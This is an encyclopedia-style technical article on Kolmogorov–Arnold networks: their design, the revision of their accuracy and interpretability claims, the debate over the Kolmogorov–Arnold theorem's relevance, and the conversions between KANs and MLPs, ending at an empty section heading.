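# Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks and Their Claims to Interpretability

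## What a Kolmogorov–Arnold network is and what was claimed for it

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is an artificial neural network in which each connection carries a learned function of one variable and each node only adds its inputs. It is an alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard network, whose connections carry plain numbers and whose nodes apply a fixed nonlinear function. A group led from MIT proposed KANs in an April 2024 preprint, and the peer-reviewed version, *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The name refers to Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who showed in the 1950s that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain can be written using only sums and continuous functions of one variable. The group's main claims were that a KAN would be more accurate than an MLP of the same size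 and that a person could read a trained KAN, sometimes well enough to write down a formula.

### From the MLP to the KAN layer

An MLP passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each node multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function such as max(0, z) to the total. Training changes only the weights and constants. A wide enough MLP can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but its weights are hard to interpret. A weight of 0.37 means little by itself, because its effect depends on the node's other inputs and on the fixed function.

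A KAN puts a whole function where the MLP has a weight. If a layer receives the values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, node $j$ of the next layer holds

$$x_j^{\text{next}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_{ji}(x_i),$$

where $\phi_{ji}$ is the edge function on the connection from node $i$ to node $j$. A layer with n inputs and m outputs therefore has n × m edge functions. To make a deeper network one stacks layers, and a list of node counts gives the network's shape: a [2,5,1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output. The 1950s theorem corresponds to the shape [n, 2n+1, 1]. Liu and colleagues allowed any width and depth, and they train the result by backpropagation, the same gradient method that trains MLPs.

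### What an edge function consists of

In the original implementation each edge function has the form

$$\phi(x) = w_b\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x) + w_s \sum_m c_m B_m(x).$$

SiLU(x) = x/(1+e⁻ˣ) is a fixed smooth curve, close to zero for large negative x and close to x for large positive x. The $B_m$ are B-spline basis functions, smooth bumps that are each nonzero only on a short interval. The coefficient $c_m$ sets the height of bump m, so adjusting it changes the curve only on that bump's interval. Training adjusts the coefficients and the two scale factors $w_b$ and $w_s$.

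The SiLU term is there to make training easier. A cubic spline is locally a polynomial of degree 3, so composing three layers of them gives a polynomial of degree 27, which causes numerical problems. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, networks with a SiLU or linear term had learned the right curves within ten optimisation steps, while a network with neither had not.

Two settings control the spline. The grid size G is the number of intervals in the input range, so a larger G allows finer detail. The spline order k is the degree of the polynomial pieces. Setting k = 1 gives straight segments, and the usual choice, k = 3, gives cubic pieces that join smoothly. Each edge has G + k basis functions, or eight for G = 5 and k = 3. Training can also start with a coarse grid and refine it along the way, using least squares to fit a finer spline to the current one. Liu and colleagues found that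 a network started at G = 20 easily got stuck, but that increasing G from 3 to 5, 10 and then 20 avoided this.

A spline's grid also has to cover the range of its inputs, which can't be known in advance in a hidden layer because the values reaching an edge drift as the earlier layers learn. A little way beyond the end of the grid, all the bumps are zero, so the spline contributes nothing. The software therefore moves the grids during training. With G = 5, a grid starts at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If the incoming values turn out to run from −3 to 3, the grid points become −3, −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3.

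A KAN has more parameters than an MLP of the same shape. With L layers of width N, a KAN has on the order of N²L(G+k) parameters and an MLP has on the order of N²L. An MLP with as many parameters as a given KAN can thus be roughly √G times wider. In one image-fitting comparison, Liu and colleagues therefore compared a KAN of width 128 and G = 10 with an MLP of width 404. They argue that KANs usually need a much smaller N, an empirical claim that does not follow from the definition.

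### The product of two numbers, worked by hand

KAN nodes cannot multiply, so a network that computes xy has to get the product out of sums and one-variable functions. Liu and colleagues trained a [2,5,1] KAN on this task and then pruned it, which means removing the hidden nodes that contribute almost nothing. A [2,2,1] KAN remained, and its edge functions were straight lines and parabolas. They exploit the identity

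$$2xy = (x+y)^2 - (x^2+y^2).$$

With the scale factors simplified, the edges into the first hidden node carry x and y unchanged, and those into the second carry x² and y². The edge from the first hidden node to the output squares its input and halves the result, and the edge from the second multiplies its input by −½. For x = 3 and y = 2, the hidden nodes hold 3 + 2 = 5 and 9 + 4 = 13, and the output is (25 − 13)/2 = 6. If x and y each range from −3 to 3, the first hidden node ranges from −6 to 6 and the second from 0 to 18, which is why grids have to move.

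A KAN needs at least two hidden nodes to multiply x and y if the inputs can be zero. With one hidden node, it computes g(a(x) + b(y)) for some continuous functions a, b and g. At x = 0 the output must be 0 for every y, so g must be zero on the whole interval that a(0) + b(y) covers. But if x changes slightly, the sum is still inside that interval for some nonzero y, and the network returns 0 where the product is not 0. One hidden node is enough for strictly positive numbers, because xy = exp(log x + log y). The KAN that Liu and colleagues trained to divide positive numbers settled on a similar formula, exp(log x − log y), with shape [2,1,1].

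Another [2,2,1] KAN can multiply x and y using the identity 4xy = (x+y)² − (x−y)², which Liu and colleagues use when they build KANs by hand. For the same inputs, its hidden nodes hold 5 and 1, and the output is (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Two people reading these two networks would describe the second hidden node quite differently, though both networks compute the same function.

A KAN of shape [2,2,1] has six edges. At G = 5 and k = 3, each edge has eight coefficients and two scale factors, which makes 60 parameters in total. An MLP of the same shape has nine.

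### The claims, and how their wording changed

The preprint of April 2024 made five claims for the design:

- Much smaller KANs match or beat much larger MLPs at fitting data and at solving partial differential equations. On one such equation a KAN with about 100 parameters reached a mean squared error of 10⁻⁷, against 10⁻⁵ for an MLP with about 10,000.
- The error of a KAN falls faster than that of an MLP as parameters are added. For cubic splines the theory predicts a fall with the fourth power of the parameter count.
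- A KAN that learns one task and then another does not forget the first, because each B-spline coefficient affects only a short stretch of the curve.
- People can look at a trained KAN, understand it and interact with it.
- KANs help scientists to discover or rediscover laws, with knot theory and the physics of electron localisation as the examples.

Gunnar_Zarncke (2024) copied the first abstract to the forum LessWrong on 1 May 2024, in the post *KAN*. The abstract stated that KANs outperform MLPs in accuracy and interpretability, without limiting the claim by size or subject, and ended with the prospect of "further improving today's deep learning models which rely heavily on MLPs". Early objections appeared in the comments under the post. A user called wecacuee, who had written a review of the preprint, judged it "more hype than substance" and argued that KANs are MLPs with splines as activation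 functions and that the theorem they are named after contributes hardly anything. Another user, mako yass, fairly asked what faster scaling per parameter means when each parameter of a KAN seems to involve more computation than a parameter of an MLP, a question that parameter counts alone cannot answer.

In a later revision of the preprint, Liu and colleagues confined their claims of better accuracy and interpretability to "small-scale AI + Science tasks". In the abstract of the conference version, they recommended KANs "especially when interpretability is desired", put interpretability ahead of accuracy, and limited the accuracy claim to function fitting and partial differential equations. They also replaced the sentence about improving today's deep learning models with an admission that KANs can be slower to train.

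Liu and colleagues qualify their claims more in the body of the conference paper than in its abstract. They write that nobody should expect the scaling law to hold for all machine-learning applications, since it rests on a strong assumption about the target function. They also warn against taking the differential-equation result as an immediate practical improvement, because reaching the theoretical rate took a particular optimiser and grid refinement. The main text still states that KANs can learn continually without catastrophic forgetting, but the appendix it refers to calls the demonstration "somewhat trivial", credits the local activation functions rather than the KAN architecture, and reports that a deeper KAN partly loses the ability. In the conclusion, Liu and colleagues name the small scale of the examples as the major limitation and accept as reasonable the criticism that KANs can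 be rewritten as MLPs and vice versa.

So a result that refutes the April 2024 wording may not refute the 2025 wording, and it matters which one a critic means. As the accuracy claims shrank, the case for KANs came to depend more on interpretability. By 2025 it depended mostly on that claim, which is probably the hardest of the five to define precisely.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

In the multiplication example, anyone who looks at the six curves can write down the formula and from it understand the network completely. This is part of why the small examples are so persuasive. In larger or less tidy networks, someone can see the components without obtaining a formula, or obtain a formula without understanding the whole, so each of the three needs its own kind of evidence.

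Every edge function in a KAN is a curve that one can plot. How much the plots help depends on how many curves there are and what they look like. A [784,100,10] KAN that Liu and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits has 79,400 edge functions. Even a few dozen can be too many. On a four-variable function built from squares, sines and an exponential, a [4,2,1,1] KAN learned 11 smooth curves, while a [4,9,1] KAN, one layer too shallow for the problem, had 45, some of them oscillating wildly. The curves can also change from one training run to the next. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an unlucky random seed left a pruned network larger than necessary, and without a penalty that favours using few edges, many of the functions were duplicates. Useful evidence would show whether retraining on the same data gives the same curves, and whether people who study the curves draw correct conclusions.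 Most of the experience with the second question comes from additive models, an older family whose output is a sum of one-variable curves.

To get a formula from a KAN, someone must then replace each learned curve with a named function such as a sine or a logarithm. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on exp(J₀(20x) + y²), where J₀ is a Bessel function, an oscillating function common in physics. The network reproduced the oscillations, but the software can identify the curve as a Bessel function only if a user has added that function to the list of candidates. Liu and colleagues count this example in favour of KANs, because symbolic regression, which searches for formulas directly, would fail without the function on its list, whereas the KAN still shows the curve. The natural test is to generate data from a known formula and see whether a KAN and symbolic regression each recover it. Case reports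 are weaker evidence. In the worked example in Liu and colleagues' paper, a hypothetical user recognises the right functions from the plots, and it is hard to tell how much of the formula the user supplied.

Understanding the whole network means being able to say how it gets from input to output, where it will go wrong, and what would happen if one changed a part. Neither plots nor a compact network guarantees this. For example, Liu and colleagues built a KAN by hand for the relativistic rule for adding two velocities, (u+v)/(1+uv), with speeds as fractions of the speed of light. Their construction needed five layers, but training and pruning produced a KAN with two. They could explain in hindsight why two were enough: if one converts each velocity to a quantity called rapidity, arctanh u, the rapidities simply add, and tanh turns the sum back into a velocity. A reader who had never met rapidity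 would see the same few curves but would not know why adding them works. Liu and colleagues concede that such compression "may make interpretability subtle". To show understanding, someone has to state what a whole network is doing and then check it, by predicting the output on new inputs or by altering a component and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected. To show that this is possible beyond small scientific functions, the network would also have to be too large for its formula to fit on one line.

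Approximation theorems and accuracy comparisons are not evidence for or against any of the three, because a KAN can be accurate but unreadable. The digit classifier, with its 79,400 curves, suggests as much. An experiment that swaps KANs into a large language or image model and matches the old accuracy is not evidence either, unless somebody then reads the edge functions.

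## Mathematical arguments on whether the representation theorem supports the design

Liu and colleagues present the Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem as the KAN counterpart to the universal approximation theorem for MLPs. Researchers have disagreed since the late 1980s about whether the theorem is relevant to networks that learn from data, and most of their arguments also apply to KANs.

### The theorem and its origin

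Let n be at least 2. There are n(2n+1) continuous functions $\phi_{q,p}$ on the interval [0,1] such that every continuous function f on the n-dimensional unit cube has the exact form

$$f=\Phi_1(s_1)+\Phi_2(s_2)+\dots+\Phi_{2n+1}(s_{2n+1}),\quad\text{with}\quad s_q=\phi_{q,1}(x_1)+\dots+\phi_{q,n}(x_n),$$

for some continuous one-variable functions $\Phi_q$. The inner functions φ come first and work for every f. Only the outer functions Φ change when f changes. With two variables there are ten inner functions and five outer ones, which correspond to the 15 edges of a [2,5,1] KAN.

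The theorem grew out of the thirteenth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list. Hilbert was interested in the solutions of the general seventh-degree equation and conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables are not combinations of continuous functions of two. As the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) recounts, Arnold disproved this in 1957, building on a paper that his teacher Kolmogorov had published the year before. Kolmogorov then proved the stronger statement above, in which addition is the only operation that combines two numbers.

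People often quote the theorem too broadly. Liu and colleagues write that, in a sense, "the only true multivariate function is addition". Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, objects that the original theorem covers only continuous functions, and that operations such as division are not continuous. He also corrects the frequent claim that the theorem holds on any bounded domain, since the domain must also be closed. For example, 1/(xy) is continuous on the square 0 < x, y < 1 but grows without limit near two of its edges, which a finite sum of continuous functions on closed intervals cannot do. Ismailov later showed that the broad claims are true, though they don't follow from Kolmogorov's theorem, by extending the formula to discontinuous functions and to all bounded domains, with outer functions that may be discontinuous.

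These corrections probably matter little to someone training a KAN on a closed range of data. It matters more that Liu and colleagues introduce the formula "for a smooth f", because a reader could easily take this to mean that a smooth f has smooth inner and outer functions, which is not true in general.

### How the same inner functions can work for every f

Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, proves a simpler version of the theorem. For example, interleaving the decimal digits of x = 0.27 and y = 0.35 gives the code 0.2375. This code is a sum of one-variable functions, because x contributes 0.2070 and y contributes 0.0305. Reading every other digit of the code recovers x and y. The outer function g maps each code to the value of f at the corresponding point, so g(0.2375) = f(0.27, 0.35). The inner functions only label the points of the square,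 so g contains all the information about f.

This version needs only one hidden node, but its functions are discontinuous. The code 0.4999 stands for the point (0.49, 0.99), and 0.5000 stands for (0.5, 0). Even for f(x,y) = y, g has to drop from 1 to 0 as the code passes 0.5.

Kolmogorov made all the functions continuous. *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* (Kůrková, 1991) explains his inner functions as a refinement of the devil's staircase, a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although it is flat almost everywhere. The flat steps divide the cube into small boxes, and the inner sum gives each box its own range of values. This fails in the gaps between the boxes, where the staircase climbs. Kolmogorov therefore used 2n+1 copies of the staircase, shifted so that their gaps fall in different places. At any point, each of the n coordinates lies in a gap of at most one copy, so at least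 n+1 copies still work. With two variables, at least three of the five copies work at any given point.

### Why the inner functions are rough

Kolmogorov made the formula exact by replacing each step of the staircase with smaller steps and repeating this without end. The result is a strictly increasing curve with a fractal graph. Other constructions give somewhat smoother curves, but according to Ismailov the inner functions can at best be Lipschitz, meaning their steepness is limited but they can still have corners.

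Anatoli Vitushkin had already found a more general obstacle in 1954, which Poggio and Girosi (1989) describe in an appendix to *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*. For every r, there are functions of two variables with r continuous derivatives that no finite combination of sums and one-variable functions with r continuous derivatives can represent, regardless of the number of layers.

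Vitushkin measured the complexity of a class of functions by dividing the number of derivatives by the number of variables. A lower ratio means a more complex class, and combinations of functions from a less complex class cannot represent every function in a more complex one. For example, functions of three variables with three derivatives have ratio 1, and functions of one variable with two derivatives have ratio 2, so some functions of the first kind are not combinations of functions of the second. Poggio and Girosi remark that Hilbert was right to think some functions are too complex to build out of simpler ones. His mistake was to measure complexity by the number of variables alone.

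### "Irrelevant" and "relevant"

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen proposed Kolmogorov's theorem as a foundation for multilayer neural networks. Girosi and Poggio (1989) disputed this in *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*. They raised two objections, which they also set out in a longer memo that year.

One objection is that the inner functions in Kolmogorov's formula are too rough. A representation must be smooth to generalise from examples and tolerate noise. Rougher functions also need more binary digits to store at a given accuracy, so a computer with finite precision would reproduce the formula badly.

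The other objection is that learning adjusts the parameters of units whose form is fixed, but Kolmogorov's outer functions take a new form for each f and have no list of parameters to adjust. Describing an outer function also takes at least as many bits as describing f. Poggio and Girosi concluded that a stable and usable exact representation "seems hopeless", though they left open whether good approximate ones exist.

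Kůrková replied that it is enough for a neural network to approximate a function. If the refinement of the staircase stops after finitely many rounds, its steps can be smooth and built from sigmoids, the S-shaped functions that MLPs of the time used at their nodes. The outer functions also become sums of sigmoids, with parameters that depend on f. She used this construction to prove that an MLP with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function on the cube to any desired accuracy.

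Her reasoning carries over to KANs. A spline with enough intervals can closely approximate any continuous curve, including the rough ones in Kolmogorov's formula. Therefore, for any continuous f on the cube and any permitted error, some spline KAN of shape [n, 2n+1, 1] with a fine enough grid approximates f to within that error. Splines also supply the parameters that Girosi and Poggio found missing.

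But it gives KANs no advantage over MLPs. Cybenko (1989) thought exact representation by a finite network was "asking for too much", but had proved that one hidden layer of sigmoids can approximate any continuous function. Kůrková acknowledged this and similar results, and defended her longer route because it shows how to construct the network and how many units it needs.

### The cost of the approximation

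Kůrková's construction uses nm(m+1) units in the first hidden layer and m²(m+1)ⁿ in the second, where m grows as the permitted error shrinks. With n = 4 and m = 10, the layers have 440 and about 1.5 million units. Schmidt-Hieber points out that such a network has more than m⁴⁺ⁿ weights, while standard approximation methods reach the same accuracy with about mⁿ. In this example, the network needs more than 100 million weights, compared with about 10,000 for the standard methods.

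He then removes the waste with a better code. He interleaves the binary digits of the inputs, doubles each digit, and reads the result in base three. Because the codes contain only the digits 0 and 2, there are gaps between them, and points far apart in the cube never have nearly equal codes, so g keeps some of the smoothness of f. A deep network can calculate the codes efficiently by extracting the binary digits one at a time. Schmidt-Hieber argues that the theorem is more naturally interpreted as a deep network in which most of the layers calculate the inner function and only the last depends on f.

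The outer function still needs many parameters. Suppose that f has four inputs and that its output never changes faster than the inputs do. With five binary digits per input, Schmidt-Hieber's bound guarantees an error of at most 1/16. Calculating the code takes on the order of 20 parameters, but g has to supply a separate value for each of 2²⁰ codes, about a million. This is the same order of magnitude as the standard methods require. Girosi and Poggio's point about complexity therefore still holds despite Kůrková's reply. One can approximate the outer function with parameters, but for a general f there will be a great many of them.

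Making f smoother doesn't help this construction either. If f has ten inputs and returns the last one, two codes that differ by about 10⁻¹⁴ can require outputs that differ by 1/8. A person could in principle plot g, but no plot would be fine enough to read.

Mathematicians have continued to look for better-behaved approximate versions. *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025) gives one in which the inner and outer functions all have two continuous derivatives, as cubic splines do, but describes any search for a smooth exact version as futile. This limits how readable a KAN of fixed shape can be when it approximates a function that has no smooth exact representation under Vitushkin's theorem. If the edge functions and their derivatives stayed within fixed limits as the error went to zero, the curves would converge to a smooth exact representation,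 which is impossible. The curves therefore have to become steeper or more sharply bent as the fit improves, which makes them harder to read.

*Kolmogorov–Arnold stability* (2025) addresses the worry about noise by examining whether suitable outer functions still exist after an adversary distorts the inner workings of the representation in a known way. They do for any countable collection of distortions, but continuous families of distortions can prevent this.

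### Depth and typical functions

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem "was basically sentenced to death in machine learning", but they are optimistic for two reasons. First, a KAN is not limited to the theorem's two layers and 2n+1 hidden nodes. Second, they argue that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and have a sparse compositional structure, meaning that they consist of simple steps that each involve only a few quantities. They compare this view to that of physicists, who often care more about typical cases than about the worst case.

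Their example is

$$f=e^{\sin a+\sin b},\quad\text{with}\quad a=x_1^2+x_2^2\quad\text{and}\quad b=x_3^2+x_4^2.$$

A [4,2,1,1] KAN can represent exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) with smooth edge functions. In the first layer, one hidden node receives x₁² and x₂², the other receives x₃² and x₄², and the remaining four edges are zero. The second layer applies a sine to each sum and adds the results. The last edge applies the exponential. A two-layer KAN can apply only one more function after the first addition, but this formula requires two, a sine and then an exponential.

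Liu and colleagues say that f "may not admit" a two-layer representation with smooth functions, but they don't prove that none exists. The obvious construction fails, though a wider network might represent f in a less obvious way, much as a KAN multiplies two numbers by squaring their sum. The wild oscillations in their [4,9,1] KAN for this function are consistent with their suspicion, but they are evidence only about the solution that training produced, and a smooth one could still exist.

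The example shows that an extra layer can make a smooth representation easy to find, but not that depth does this in general. Liu and colleagues say that they know of no version of the theorem for deeper KANs. Adding layers that pass their input on unchanged gives a trivial version, but it makes none of the functions smoother. Vitushkin's theorem rules out the version that would help, in which every smooth function has a smooth representation once the network is deep enough. The representation theorem therefore does not guarantee that a deep KAN with smooth edge functions can represent a given function exactly. Liu and colleagues' own approximation theorem assumes that f has a smooth KAN representation, which is what is in doubt. *Singularity Formation* (2026), which repeats their argument almost word for word, still claims only that deeper and wider networks "potentially" have more expressive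 power with smooth functions.

The case for the design therefore depends mostly on the claim about typical functions. That claim is plausible, and Poggio himself has since argued something similar in *Foundations of Deep Learning* (2023), where he says that compositional sparsity, with smooth constituent functions, is the key principle behind the success of machine learning. But his argument is about deep networks in general, and his examples are convolutional networks and transformers. If he is right, the structure of typical functions also explains why MLPs work, and it gives no particular reason to put the learned functions on the edges. His argument also doesn't establish that the simple steps of a typical function are sums and one-variable functions with few enough terms for a person to follow. Textbook formulas often have this form, but nobody has shown that the functions for recognising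 a face or predicting the next word do.

Kratsios and Furuya (2025), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, prove that KANs with added skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, can approximate every function in a broad family of smoothness classes at the best possible rate. This result supports the universality of deep KANs better than the 1957 theorem does. However, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), a preprint on the curse of dimensionality, derives worst-case limits for spline KANs of any depth on general classes of smooth functions. Faster rates require a further assumption about the target function. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, prove a learning rate that does not depend on the number of inputs, and they attribute it to "the assumed KAN structure of the target". None of these results shows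 that an arbitrary smooth function has a smooth KAN representation.

### From existence to learning and reading

If a two-layer KAN fits a continuous function badly, the existence theorem rules out the explanation that the architecture cannot represent the function. The grid may be too coarse, there may be too little data, or training may have stopped at a poor solution. The theorem does not help determine which of these happened, because it does not involve data or a training method.

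Ismailov's example shows that the existence of a good approximation does not mean that training can find it. He constructs a single smooth activation function with which an MLP, using only 2n+1 units in its second hidden layer, can approximate every continuous function of n variables to any accuracy. To build this activation function, he lists all polynomials with rational coefficients and places a copy of each on its own stretch of the number line. The network can then approximate a one-variable curve by shifting the input to the stretch that holds a suitable polynomial. Neighbouring stretches hold unrelated polynomials, so a training method that improves its parameters in small steps has nothing to guide it to the right one.

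The theorem is an even worse guide to readability. In Kolmogorov's representation the inner functions are the same for every f, so studying all ten inner curves of a two-variable function would teach someone nothing about that function. Poggio and Girosi report a version by Jean-Pierre Kahane in which almost any choice of increasing continuous functions will work, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost any". Two people could therefore represent the same f exactly with entirely different inner curves.

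Having few curves does not help either. Schmidt-Hieber quotes a version of the theorem with one outer function and one inner function, which the network uses in shifted copies. By that count, two plots are enough for any continuous function of a hundred variables. *Two fixed functions can approximate any continuous function* (2026) goes further, using the same two functions for every target and combining them only by addition and composition. That leaves no learned curves to inspect, and all the information is in the order in which the functions are combined.

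The KAN that multiplies two numbers is readable because its lines and parabolas come from an algebraic identity for products, not from Kolmogorov's construction. None of them would serve as a universal inner function. A readable KAN needs a target with a short, smooth formula of this kind and training that finds this formula rather than one of the many other representations that fit the data equally well. How often both conditions hold is an empirical question.

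## Mathematical arguments on how the two kinds of network convert into each other

The LessWrong commenter who described KANs as MLPs with splines as activation functions had a sound mathematical point. One can rewrite either kind of network as the other with a few lines of algebra. But the rewriting can change the network's size and how it trains, so the equivalence alone doesn't show how the two compare in accuracy or readability.

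### A KAN layer as a linear map on fixed features

If the SiLU term is left out and the spline grids stay fixed, a KAN layer computes

$$x_j^{\text{next}} = \sum_i \sum_m c_{jim}\,B_m(x_i).$$

A KAN layer first replaces each input $x_i$ with its G + k basis values, which involve no learned parameters. It then takes weighted sums of all these values, with the spline coefficients as weights. In a [2,5,1] KAN with G = 5 and k = 3, the first layer turns two inputs into 16 numbers and multiplies them by a 5 × 16 matrix, the only part that training changes. The SiLU term adds one more fixed feature per input.

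*On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs* (Wang, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a KAN with a single layer is a linear model. A deeper KAN is not linear, because the inputs to its second layer depend on the weights of the first. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the original KAN paper.

### Building splines from ReLUs

Many MLPs use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is flat up to zero and then rises with slope 1. For k = 1, the B-splines are triangular bumps, or hats. The hat that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2 is

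$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

The first term gives a slope of 1, the second changes it to −1 after x = 1, and the third flattens the curve after x = 2. At x = 1.5 the sum is 1.5 − 1 + 0 = 0.5, and at x = 5 it is 5 − 8 + 3 = 0.

Any piecewise-linear curve can be written as a sum of ReLUs that change slope where the curve does. Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025) use this in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* to convert whole KANs into ReLU networks, with one ReLU for each segment of an edge function. The weights printed in their proof fail for some inputs, including negative ones, but the number of ReLUs is correct for any curve with at least one kink.

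Smoother splines need powers of ReLU. Qiu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *PowerMLP*, give a general formula. Writing r for ReLU, the cubic bump on the grid points 0 to 4 is

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\left[r(x)^3 - 4r(x-1)^3 + 6r(x-2)^3 - 4r(x-3)^3 + r(x-4)^3\right].$$

Numerical analysts use the coefficients 1, −2, 1 and 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 to estimate second and fourth derivatives from evenly spaced values. *Multilevel Training for Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2026) shows that this pattern holds for splines of every order.

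An ordinary ReLU network can only approximate a cubic spline, because its output is piecewise linear. Powers of ReLU can't reproduce SiLU exactly, because SiLU is not piecewise polynomial. Wang and colleagues therefore leave SiLU out of their theorem on converting KANs to MLPs, while Qiu and colleagues add SiLU terms to the layers of their MLP, which they call a PowerMLP.

### From an MLP to a KAN

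The other direction is simpler. Let $z_i$ be the total at node i of an MLP before the node applies its fixed function σ. The next layer's totals are

$$z_j^{\text{next}} = \sum_i w_{ji}\,\sigma(z_i) + b_j.$$

This is already a KAN layer. Its edge functions are $w_{ji}\,\sigma(z)$, with the constant $b_j$ added to one of them. In the first layer the edge functions are straight lines, because an MLP does not apply σ to its inputs. Schoots and colleagues prove this conversion for MLPs of any depth, and *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) gives a short proof for one hidden layer.

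Requiring the edge functions to be splines complicates the conversion in two ways. First, a spline reproduces a ReLU exactly only if it has a grid point at the kink. Wang and colleagues place one there using just two grid intervals. *P1-KAN* (2024), which builds edge functions from hat functions, also needs only two intervals if the grid points can move, but with fixed grid points it can generally only approximate a ReLU. Second, splines vanish outside their grids. Accordingly, Qiu and colleagues prove that PowerMLPs and KANs represent the same functions on any bounded box, but that PowerMLPs represent strictly more functions on the whole space.

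The conversion also shows how a KAN differs from an MLP with learned activations. In an MLP, all the edges leaving a node carry the same curve at different scales. Learning one activation function per node would change the shape of that curve, but the edges would still share it. Some controlled comparisons include such a network, with splines as the activations. A KAN learns a separate curve for each edge, so a layer with ten inputs and ten outputs has 100 curves instead of ten.

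### The size of the converted network

The published conversions have different costs. In this table, the original network has L layers of width W:

| Source | Conversion | New width | New depth | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | KAN to MLP with powers of ReLU | (G+2k+1)W² | at most 2L | from order GW²L to order G²W⁴L |
| Schoots and colleagues | piecewise-linear KAN to ReLU network | W² × segments per edge | L + 1 | no more non-zero parameters |
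| Qiu and colleagues | KAN to PowerMLP | (G+k)W² | L | no more non-zero parameters |
| Wang and colleagues | MLP to KAN | W | at most 2L | comparable |
| Schoots and colleagues | ReLU network to KAN | W | L | about four more per ReLU |
| Qiu and colleagues | PowerMLP to KAN | 2W | 2L | about k times as many, up to a constant |

The parameter counts for turning a KAN into an MLP differ mostly because of how the parameters are counted. Suppose a KAN has width 10 and five segments per edge. Each layer has 100 edges, so the MLP needs 500 ReLUs per layer, and the full matrix between two such layers has 250,000 entries. Each ReLU in the later layer depends on only one of the KAN's nodes, which is a sum of 50 ReLUs, so only 25,000 entries are non-zero. ReLUs that depend on the same node use the same 50 weights, which leaves 500 different values. Wang and colleagues count the full matrix. The claim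 that the number of non-zero parameters does not grow is correct if the MLP computes the node sums in a separate linear step, which avoids copying weights.

Wang and colleagues suggest that KANs with large grids may represent some functions more efficiently than MLPs. However, their theorem gives only the size of the MLP produced by one construction. They show that the extra width is necessary when each KAN layer must become a single hidden layer and every edge has its own grid, but they do not know whether a deep MLP could be smaller.

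If all the edges leaving a node share a grid, they can also share their ReLUs. *Leveraging KANs for Expedient Training of Multichannel MLPs* (Actor, Southworth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to rewrite a KAN as a "multichannel" MLP, in which each node's value passes through several ReLUs with different thresholds. The rewritten network has the same number of parameters as the KAN.

Schoots and colleagues also argue that KANs are efficient because they can divide the input space into more linear regions per parameter than ReLU networks can. But they compare only upper bounds, and the bound for KANs is loose. For a layer with two inputs, two outputs and five segments per edge, the bound is 5⁴ = 625 regions. The two edges leaving each input have at most eight kinks between them, which divide that input's range into at most nine intervals, so the layer has at most 9 × 9 = 81 regions.

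### How the choice of basis affects training

Hats and ReLUs can describe the same curves, but they respond differently to training. Changing the coefficient of one hat moves the curve only under that hat, such as between 0 and 2, whereas changing the coefficient of one ReLU changes the curve's slope everywhere to the right of its kink. To raise a single bump, training has to change three ReLU coefficients at once in the proportions 1, −2 and 1. The cancellation is even more delicate for cubic splines. At x = 5, the terms inside the brackets for the cubic bump above are 125, −256, 162, −32 and 1, which sum to zero.

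Actor and colleagues show that a gradient descent step on the spline coefficients is equivalent to a step on the ReLU coefficients after multiplying the gradient by a fixed matrix. Numerical analysts call this preconditioning. It helps when the error is much more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others, because a step small enough for the sensitive combinations makes little progress on the rest. The condition number measures this imbalance. In least-squares fitting of a single curve, it stays bounded for splines as the grid becomes finer, but grows without limit for ReLUs. Wang and colleagues cite a result that the condition number for a shallow ReLU network grows with the fourth power of the width, so a network ten times wider has one about 10,000 times larger.

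To measure the effect, Actor and colleagues trained [2,5,1] networks on a function with kinks, using either splines or ReLUs with the same grid points. They gave each schedule about the same amount of computation and averaged the mean squared error over five random starts:

| Training schedule | Parameters | Error with ReLUs | Error with splines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse grid | 55 | 0.011 | 0.0017 |
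| Fine grid | 230 | 1.35 | 0.0025 |
| Coarse grid, refined in stages | 230 | 0.011 | 0.00004 |

The two networks in each row can represent exactly the same functions, so the differences come from training. The error of 1.35 is far worse than that of guessing 0.5 every time, which would be at most 0.25 because the target values lie between 0 and 1. But the fine-grid networks were trained for only 16 passes through the data, compared with 128 for the coarse ones, so the error is evidence of slow learning rather than a permanent limit.

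In this test, an ordinary [2,30,1] MLP with 120 parameters reached an error of 0.0010, better than either spline network trained on a single grid. The large gain came from combining splines with refinement. *Multilevel Training for Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* likewise reports that refinement brings effectively no improvement with ReLUs.

These results support the defenders' view that the parametrization is the real contribution of KANs. Actor and colleagues say that KANs are equivalent to multichannel MLPs but give a better-posed optimisation problem. Critics can still reply that preconditioning is a training technique. With plain gradient descent, someone could multiply the multichannel MLP's gradients by the same matrix and get the same sequence of functions without using splines.

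### Which frequencies a network learns first

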